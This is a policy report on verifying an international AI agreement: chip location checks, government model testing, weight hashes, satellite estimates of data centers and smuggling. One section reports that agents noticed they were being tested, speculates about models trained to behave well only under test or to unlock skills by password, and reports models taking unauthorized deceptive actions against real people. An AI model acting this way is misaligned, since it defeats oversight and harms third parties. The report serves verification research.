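Export officials can't visit every data center, so Avellar and Grunewald also examine cheaper methods, including inspection by video. This could use fixed cameras or a live tour in which an inspector directs an employee around the building. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but video as moderately effective, because a host could stage the scene or replace the feed with AI-generated footage.

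To make faking harder, each fixed camera could authenticate itself cryptographically and stay in view of another camera. On a live video tour, the inspector could ask the employee to hold up a code or open a server the employee didn't expect to open. A mock inspection could test these defenses by having one team inspect the site in person and another inspect it by video, with the same fakes planted for both to find.

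BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or another American office for inspection. The host wouldn't have to show anyone its building, which would appeal to a secretive government. But if a chip arrived on time, inspectors would know only that it had probably been in the right country, not what it had been used for.

The third method measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, found this the most promising way to locate chips. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

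Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server there sends it a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometers away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away.

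A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the connection is poor. If inspectors accepted replies of up to 30 milliseconds to allow for ordinary internet delays, a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could pass by using a dedicated fiber-optic cable, which might cut the delay to about 25 milliseconds. An adversary could also take control of the trusted server. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, since they have to be switched on and connected.

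The cost is low by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

Companies are starting to use location checks. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

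The same article cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia, but it isn't enough to show whether the chip is in a declared data center or in a warehouse across town.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends using signal delays to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up. It considers signal delays more robust than video inspections or mailed-in chips. Avellar and Grunewald view mailing more favorably, rating random returns as highly effective. CSET also wants an independent organization to run the trusted servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. China would probably insist on this, since it has little reason to trust servers run by an American chip company.

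### Inspectors as spies

A government could use inspections to steal secrets, and the host should expect this. Chinese inspectors in Texas, for example, might memorize where the guards stand, look for weak points in the cooling system or try to recruit a technician. Their equipment is also a risk. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and they recommend extensive vetting of network taps and sensors.

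China has similar suspicions of American technology. After members of Congress proposed location tracking for exported chips, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors, according to Transformer. Companies may object even if their governments don't. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, because it was worried about trade secrets.

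Managed access protects digital secrets well. Nobody can read a model's weights from outside a server, and inspectors who leave their electronics at the gate can't carry the weights off. It works less well for things that inspectors can see. They can't check the electricity supply without learning roughly where it enters the building. Repeated visits would reveal more, since a year of power readings would show a rival how fast the site was growing.

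Taking away the inspectors' electronics also forces them to rely on the host's. In 1967, that arrangement let 96% of the hosts' deceptions go undetected. One compromise would be to adapt the random choice that Britain and Norway tried with seals. The inspectors would bring several identical devices, and the host would pick one for the visit and take the others apart to look for hidden recorders.

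The risk of spying depends on the step. Counting chips mostly exposes the layout of the site, while reading logs or connecting a device to the network could expose the model weights. A host worried about spying could start by rehearsing the count in a working data center and practicing the log checks on a separate cluster that runs only publicly available models.

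## Government testing of AI models before release

Check 1B covers whether the models running in a data center obey the rules, which inspectors can't learn by counting its chips. For instance, inspectors might need to confirm that a declared model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. Governments have practiced something similar since 2024 by testing AI models, often before release. These tests served national policy and scientific cooperation, and the testers were always on friendly terms with the developer or with each other.

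### The American and British tests of 2024

In late 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which is the subject of NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. (NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, housed the American institute.)

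The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on the Claude test covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards resisted attack. The American institute asked the model multiple-choice questions about practical biology. Without software tools, the model did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings from publication.

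The testers had limited time with the model and spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost. They also expected users to find better techniques after the release. These limits make a test likely to underestimate a model. Testers know that a model can do a dangerous task once it has done it, but a failure may mean only that they didn't try hard enough.

Each institute ran its own tests, so the report couldn't show whether two governments would get the same result from the same test.

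### One model, three scores

An international network of AI safety institutes looked into that question. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong. The network has published three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
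| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School math, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | 14 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 (multilingual part) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests | 10 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models in the main tests | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, European Union, France, South Korea |

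The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the 2024 pilot, in which three teams gave the same math problems to Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. The American team put its uncertainty at half a percentage point, so chance was unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap between its score and the Singaporean team's. If a host had supplied each team's copy, the Singaporean team could reasonably have suspected that it had received a weaker model.

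The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The reading-comprehension scores differed because the teams put different amounts of effort into their prompts. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the United Kingdom used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. None of these scores was a mistake, but if a treaty had banned models that scored above 80, only the American team would have reported a violation. An agreement would have to specify both the limit and how much effort testers should put into getting a high score.

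In the multilingual exercise, members translated over 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The safeguards usually worked slightly less well in those languages. Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language to see whether a different computing setup changed the results.

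The last exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two AI models grade the agents' behavior and compared the grades with those of human reviewers. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

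The hacking tests showed how much luck can affect a result. In one set of 79 tasks, with ten attempts at each, one model had mixed results on 45 tasks and the other on 39. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail a single attempt 80% of the time, but all ten attempts only 11% of the time. A retest by another government could therefore find an ability that the original test missed, even if everyone had been honest.

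Not every participant in an exercise ran a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada, though much richer than Kenya, has no documented record of running a model in any of the three exercises.

Allies can divide the work like this because they trust each other's results. Rivals would probably each want to run the tests themselves, as American and Soviet scientists did when they brought their own instruments in 1988. The repeat runs by Japan and Australia are a better model for testing between rivals than the network's other work.

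### From joint exercises to written guidance

In December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, which the United States skipped. Since then the network has mostly worked on common methods.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed by February 2026. They agreed, for example, that testers should state their objective before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not agreed on how much testers should share when a model's abilities are dangerous.

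The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests that software can grade, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A treaty would need rules for most of these. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

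### American testing in 2026

The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

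On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to *AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mintz. The order covers models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold and rules out any compulsory license.

Officials presented the detailed framework to leading companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources quoted in the press. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government asked for model versions as close as possible to the final product. It would keep them in high-security environments, log all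 access in detail and limit use by the developer's own staff. Models with downloadable weights seem to fall outside the framework.

In September a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A government can run secret tests on its own companies if they tolerate it, but China could hardly sign a treaty whose limits only American officials had read. Rivals would need to agree openly on the limits and keep only the test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

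The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president welcomed it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

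On 3 December, the companies and the heads of the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and their deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

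The accord could give companies useful practice at admitting outsiders. But auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Lucid, by contrast, has no say in the attacks on its European testbed. The value of the new audits will depend partly on whether auditors can choose what to examine and publish unfavorable findings.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so American officials can test those models without asking permission, much as they can photograph a missile base by satellite. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models alongside American ones.

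Testers of open-weight models have more freedom in some ways than those who depend on a developer for access. They can take as long as they like, remove the safeguards themselves, and repeat the test years later on the same file. The developer also can't give them a special version without releasing it to everyone.

Testers can only examine what a company has chosen to publish. The company could keep a stronger model for itself or its government, and its chatbot might run a different version from the published one. Testers could send the chatbot questions to find out, but the company would see them and could prepare for them next time.

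The arrangement is also lopsided, because Chinese officials can download American models such as Llama but not the closed models of Anthropic or OpenAI. Under a treaty that relied on published weights, the United States could examine China's models much more thoroughly than China could examine America's. China might respond by telling its companies to stop publishing weights.

### What rivals could copy

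Rival governments could start by repeating the 2024 pilot almost unchanged. They could choose a published model and a harmless test, write down their methods in advance, run the test separately and then explain any differences in their results. Neither side would reveal any secrets, and both would learn how much the results of two honest teams can differ. Each side would need to know this before accusing the other of cheating.

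Tests of an unreleased model would be harder to share. The 2024 teams found their mistakes by reading the transcripts together, but a developer would not want a rival to read thousands of its unreleased model's answers, and some answers might contain instructions for a weapon. An information barrier that reveals only the verdict would protect the answers, but it would also have prevented the 2024 teams from discovering that Singapore's software was misreading them.

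Practicing on a published model would remove many such errors before the secret test, but some might return because a new model may format its answers differently. The testers could ask to read a small random sample of answers to harmless questions, which would expose most formatting problems without revealing much.

Rivals could also agree on what a joint report would include. It might state the test's purpose, the method, the score and its uncertainty, but leave out the questions and answers. Testers could give the host a hash of the question set before seeing the model, so that they could later prove they hadn't changed the questions. In a dispute, they could reveal the questions to an agreed referee, who would check them against the hash.

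The voluntary basis of this testing does not carry over to verifying an agreement. CAISI tests American models because their developers agree to it, and the 30-day review is also voluntary. States send the IAEA voluntary reports too, but Krawec points out that these supplement mandatory declarations. For AI, compulsory requirements are only starting to appear in domestic law. Illinois lawmakers, for example, passed an act this year that requires annual independent audits of the largest developers' safety practices.

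Another weakness is that the developer chooses which model to submit, and when. The US government's request for nearly finished versions helps, because an early version may lack abilities that later training adds. But a review before release does not cover models that the developer never plans to release. A government breaking a treaty would probably use its most dangerous model in secret, so inspectors would have to discover the model through records of computing work.

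### Is the tested model the one in use?

US AISI and UK AISI warned that tests of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet might produce different findings. Companies update their models for ordinary reasons, such as fixing faults or cutting costs. A cheating host could also submit a harmless model for testing and then use another.

Repeating the test on the public version would catch only a crude swap of one model for another. The 2024 pilot showed that honest teams can get quite different scores from identical weights, so a gap in scores wouldn't prove a swap. A careful cheat could also make the two models score the same, for example by training the public one to reveal a dangerous skill only after someone types a password.

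A hash of the weights is a much better check. The procedure could work like this:

1. The developer loads the model into the secure test environment. Computers there calculate a hash of its weights, and both sides record it.
2. Testers examine that copy, so they know the hash belongs to the model they tested.
3. After release, inspectors use recomputation to check that a random sample of the model's work came from the recorded weights. Attestation might eventually make this quicker.
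4. Before each update, the developer submits a new hash, and the agreement's rules determine which tests to repeat.

Step 3 is the weakest. A company could show inspectors the approved file while its servers ran something else, so the hash is useful only if inspectors can match it to the work those servers did. The recomputation systems that could do this are still at the pilot stage.

Step 4 would cause trouble even for honest companies. A developer that updated its model every week would be about four versions ahead of the tested one by the end of a 30-day review. Exempting small changes would be risky, because a little extra training can restore an ability that the developer had removed. It would be safer to repeat a short set of tests after every update and the full set a few times a year.

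The hash also covers only the weights. A company might add a search engine after the test, or turn off a filter that blocks dangerous questions. In the American biology tests, Claude outperformed the human experts on DNA and protein questions once it had access to tools. Developers would therefore have to declare the tools, filters and standing instructions that go with each model, and inspectors would have to check those too.

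CAISI's practice of testing models without safeguards adds another complication. If the safeguard is a separate filter, the developer can switch it off without changing the hash of the weights. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the version without refusals has different weights and a different hash. The developer could exploit this by giving testers an unrelated, weaker model. Inspectors could rule this out by having trusted computers repeat the extra training that turned one version into the other.

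### When the model recognizes a test

Even the right model may not behave normally during testing. In the network's agent exercise, some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in the English tests, in which two agents each attempted 156 tasks. One agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a Social Security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

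An agent that thinks its environment is simulated may do things it would otherwise refuse, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It is worse for verification if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, because inspectors will then approve a model they should have rejected. A host might even train its model to do this, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

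Agents mentioned the simulation in seven of 312 attempts, or about 2%, but others may have noticed it without mentioning it. Much of the problem came from unconvincing tools, such as an imitation of the software site GitHub that didn't accept ordinary search commands. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools.

Realistic tests carry their own risks. The network's testers had used fake tools partly to avoid affecting the real world. In July 2026, Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, gave models real internet access and turned off important safeguards during hacking tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake GitHub accounts and sending deceptive emails. If that happened while Chinese officials were testing an American model, the victims' government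 might not believe it was an accident.

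## Tracking data centers and chips from public evidence

Inspections, monitoring equipment and model tests mostly start from a declared data center or model. Check 2B is meant to find out whether the host has undeclared ones. Researchers outside government already look for AI data centers using satellite images, building permits, company announcements and customs records. They don't need the owner's permission, so their work is an unclassified version of national technical means. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of 96 large data centers.

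### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Analysts often first learn of a data center from a news report. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so owners in the United States normally need a permit for them. The permit application often names the owner and gives the number of generators.

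OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how analysts get from an image to a number of chips:

1. They count the fans. Images of Abilene show rows of cooling units with 24 fans each. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. The answer could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same unit at different settings.
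2. They estimate the total power. Epoch AI had six estimates for Abilene, some from reports of the site's power capacity and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. The site has eight buildings, which makes about 1,180 megawatts.
3. They remove the share that goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 megawatts for the computers alone, which implies dividing the total by about 1.43. For the biggest cloud companies, Epoch AI usually divides by 1.2, which would have given 980 megawatts.
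4. They convert power to chips. Each of Abilene's Nvidia chips uses about 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, 824 megawatts would run about 395,000 chips.
5. They convert the chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Each chip at Abilene is worth about 2.5 of these, so the site has roughly a million. Epoch AI's published figure is 1,019,000.

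Step 4 can produce large errors if analysts don't know which chips are inside. If Abilene used H100s, the same electricity would support fewer than 600,000 of them. An owner can also replace old chips without changing the building much. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that computing capacity at a Google site in Nebraska will grow 4.5-fold by 2028, while power for the computers grows by only two-thirds.

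Even a company's own announcement can leave the number of chips uncertain by a factor of two, because Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a board that carries two of its main AI chips. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* took the plans for Abilene to mean 400,000 boards, or 800,000 chips. The site's estimated 1.2 gigawatts would give each of those chips 1.5 kilowatts, which is too little for the chip, its server and its cooling.

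### How far to trust the estimates

In Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI has had only one other case with a known cooling capacity, and its estimate there was also nearly exact. At sites where it could compare the cooling model with other evidence, such as a reported number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figure.

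These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference sites after finding larger errors at first. The error at a new site could therefore be larger again. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 824 megawatts, that means a range from about 590 to 1,150 megawatts.

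Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A host trying to mislead analysts could aim for an error that produces a more believable figure.

The state of construction also matters. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 gigawatts and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Another version of the same post gave half as much, though both described four of the eight buildings as operational. Opening dates are hard to judge from overhead images because a finished building may not have its servers yet.

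Later evidence has mostly agreed with Epoch AI's forecasts, but much of that evidence comes from Epoch AI itself. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by 1 July. Its latest estimate is 1.112 million. The close match shows that construction went roughly as expected, but it would not reveal an error in the cooling model or the assumed chip type, because such an error would affect both figures equally.

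### Half the world's compute, and less of China's

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In September, the figure was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate based on chip sales data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes that data. Such totals can change, as in April, when Epoch AI corrected a related dataset on chip owners that had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

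Most of the missing half is probably not secret. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. For example, Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

The database consists mostly of American sites, partly because most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 there and about 10% in China. But Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. Epoch AI's worldwide list has only 96, though many of the Chinese sites may be small and some may never have opened.

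Analysts also have fewer documents for each Chinese site. At Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, they judged which buildings were running partly by looking for colored smudges over the cooling fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave a smudge. They also looked for water vapor and parked cars. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so analysts didn't count it as fully operational until May. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the whole site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, partly using company disclosures.

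Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a larger site nearby, cites no permits or company disclosures in its estimate. It says only that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

Both estimates assume Huawei chips, which do much less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newest ones. If Horinger had the same chips as Abilene, its 170 megawatts would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. To work out how much computing Chinese data centers can do, analysts also need to know how many Nvidia chips smugglers have brought into the country.

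### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts with chips that have gone missing on the way to their official buyers. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it for smuggling that nobody has found. It assumes that investigators have found about 25% of the total, though the true share could be from 10% to 80%. Before any other adjustment, that range would imply a total of between 375,000 and 3 million. No data on chip smuggling can establish the share, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method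 gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts with the sellers inside China. Reporters have found dozens of dealers. Epoch AI multiplies a range of 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 by a typical volume of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. Including its figures for 2025 and an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, its median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on what reporters found, so they could share errors. Two earlier estimates add little confirmation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk based the other estimate on the CNAS figure.

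Trade statistics provide somewhat more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so importers may have had little reason to lie to Chinese customs. Under a treaty, however, a cheating government could falsify its own trade figures.

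C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That is less than 1% of the value in the largest smuggling case, which shows how little of the trade appears in ordinary shipping records. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

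### What the courts can confirm

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of missing chips. One is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

The other is the Super Micro case, in which smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction. The department says at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went to China.

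In October 2026, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026)). Sun's plea is good evidence that the smuggling happened, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. A smaller case provides a better check on numbers because, according to a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have arrived there.

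The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling goes unnoticed. Even a perfect count for every prosecuted case wouldn't resolve it, because those cases involve only the smugglers whom investigators caught.

### How a blind test could work

Epoch AI's estimates could become a proper trial if analysts committed to them in advance and a host then revealed the truth. The host could be a cloud company or a friendly government, with an independent referee to check its figures. One version would test how well analysts can measure a site they already know about:

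1. The referee and the host choose 20 data centers whose power use and chip numbers are not public. They include some ordinary data centers that contain few AI chips.
2. The analysts receive only the locations and satellite images. For each site, they estimate the power capacity and number of chips, and give a range for each. They send the referee a hash of their answers, so they can't revise them later.
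3. The analysts then receive the permits and company filings, and commit to a second set of answers.
4. The host reveals the equipment records, meter readings and chip inventories.

If 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, about 16 of these 20 should be. If only ten were that close, the claim would look very doubtful, because a result that poor would occur less than 1% of the time if the claim were true. The gap between the two sets of answers would show how much accuracy analysts lose without access to permits, which is roughly their situation at many Chinese sites.

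At least two teams should analyze the same images separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read an image. Two careful people might therefore count different numbers of cooling units.

A second version would test whether analysts can find a hidden site. The referee would give them a region and tell them that it contains between zero and three concealed data centers. Zero has to be possible, because analysts who knew there was something to find could keep lowering their standards until they found it. They would also lose credit for flagging the wrong buildings, because a search that mistakenly flagged 1% of 10,000 warehouses would leave inspectors with 100 false leads.

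Computing equipment for even a 10-megawatt secret test data center would cost $380 million, at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt. The host could save most of this by leaving out the chips. Data center builders already use banks of electric heaters to test power and cooling systems, and the host could run these inside an existing industrial building. A red team could try to hide the heat, for example by placing the site beside a factory that already has large cooling towers. The heaters would not reproduce the deliveries, staff or network connections of a real data center, so this would mainly test detection from images.

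The same approach could measure the detection rate, which is a major source of uncertainty in the smuggling estimates. With official permission, a company could send 20 legal shipments of chips through front companies and see how many the analysts traced. If they traced five, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% to 49%. That range is still wide, but it would be based on chip shipments rather than tax returns. Professional smugglers might hide shipments better than the company, so the measured rate would probably be an upper limit on the detection rate for real smuggling.

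### What governments could add, and what a cheat could hide

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. They give more weight to national intelligence, which can include informants, hacking and intercepted communications. An informant at an electricity company might reveal a large customer that satellite analysts had missed. Governments can also photograph a site more often than a research institute can afford to. The United States could require Nvidia to hand over its complete sales records, though these would not cover the chips China makes itself.

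Secret evidence is harder to use in a dispute because a government may be unable to show other countries how it knows about a site without exposing an informant. According to Baker and colleagues, one disadvantage of intelligence is that third parties have difficulty checking it. Public images could help, because anyone can use them to examine the building once an informant has revealed where to look.

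A cheating government would find it difficult to hide the largest sites because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes, they need massive cooling equipment. Smaller sites are a more serious problem. With Abilene's chips, about 80 megawatts of computing equipment would provide 100,000 H100-equivalents, six times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3 in 2024. As chips improve, the same capacity will fit into a smaller building every year. But Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, so a hidden cluster of fixed size would soon fall behind the leaders, though whether that matters depends on what the treaty prohibits.

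The government could also divide the cluster among ten sites of 8 megawatts each. Each site would be harder to find, but analysts would have ten chances to find one. If they had a 20% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the chance was only 2% per site, they would have an 18% chance of finding any. A blind test could show which per-site figure is closer to the truth, provided that the host hid several sites in different ways.

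Another option is to use chips in another country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, much of which Chinese users rent remotely from data centers abroad. Satellite images can show where those data centers are, but not who is using them.

Intelligence agencies could take the same blind tests as the outside analysts, to show how much their secret sources add. They would probably want to keep the results private, because a cheating government could use a published list of the sites they had missed to learn how to hide its own.

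## Tabletop exercises for disputes and challenge inspections

A suspicious satellite image or power reading rarely proves that a state has cheated. The other side has to ask for an explanation, decide whether to believe it, and perhaps demand an inspection. Playing out such a dispute in a tabletop exercise takes few resources and can show whether a treaty's rules make clear what everyone should do next.

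### The Snezhinsk exercise

American and Russian specialists held a tabletop exercise from 19 to 24 October 1998 in Snezhinsk, a closed city in the Urals where Russia designs nuclear weapons. They were preparing for inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both countries had signed two years earlier but had not taken effect. They wanted to compare how the two countries would run an inspection, find treaty provisions that the two sides read differently, and learn whether such exercises were worth repeating.

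Each country wrote one scenario and played the host in it, while the other played the inspectors. In both scenarios, a state suspected that a seismic event in another state was a nuclear test and asked for clarification. The American hosts played Pacifica, which explained that workers at a coal mine had accidentally set off all their explosives at once. Pacifica admitted it had no scientific proof and offered a newspaper article instead. An imaginary council then approved an inspection by 32 votes to 11.

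The organizers wrote these exchanges in advance, so the players took over only when the inspectors arrived. In each round, the inspectors chose where to fly, where to put seismic sensors and where to take samples. Technicians on the host's side supplied simulated results, and the inspectors planned their next round. The players covered 25 days of inspection in about two and a half days.

Both teams eventually found a hidden nuclear explosion. They also ran into several questions that the treaty didn't clearly answer:

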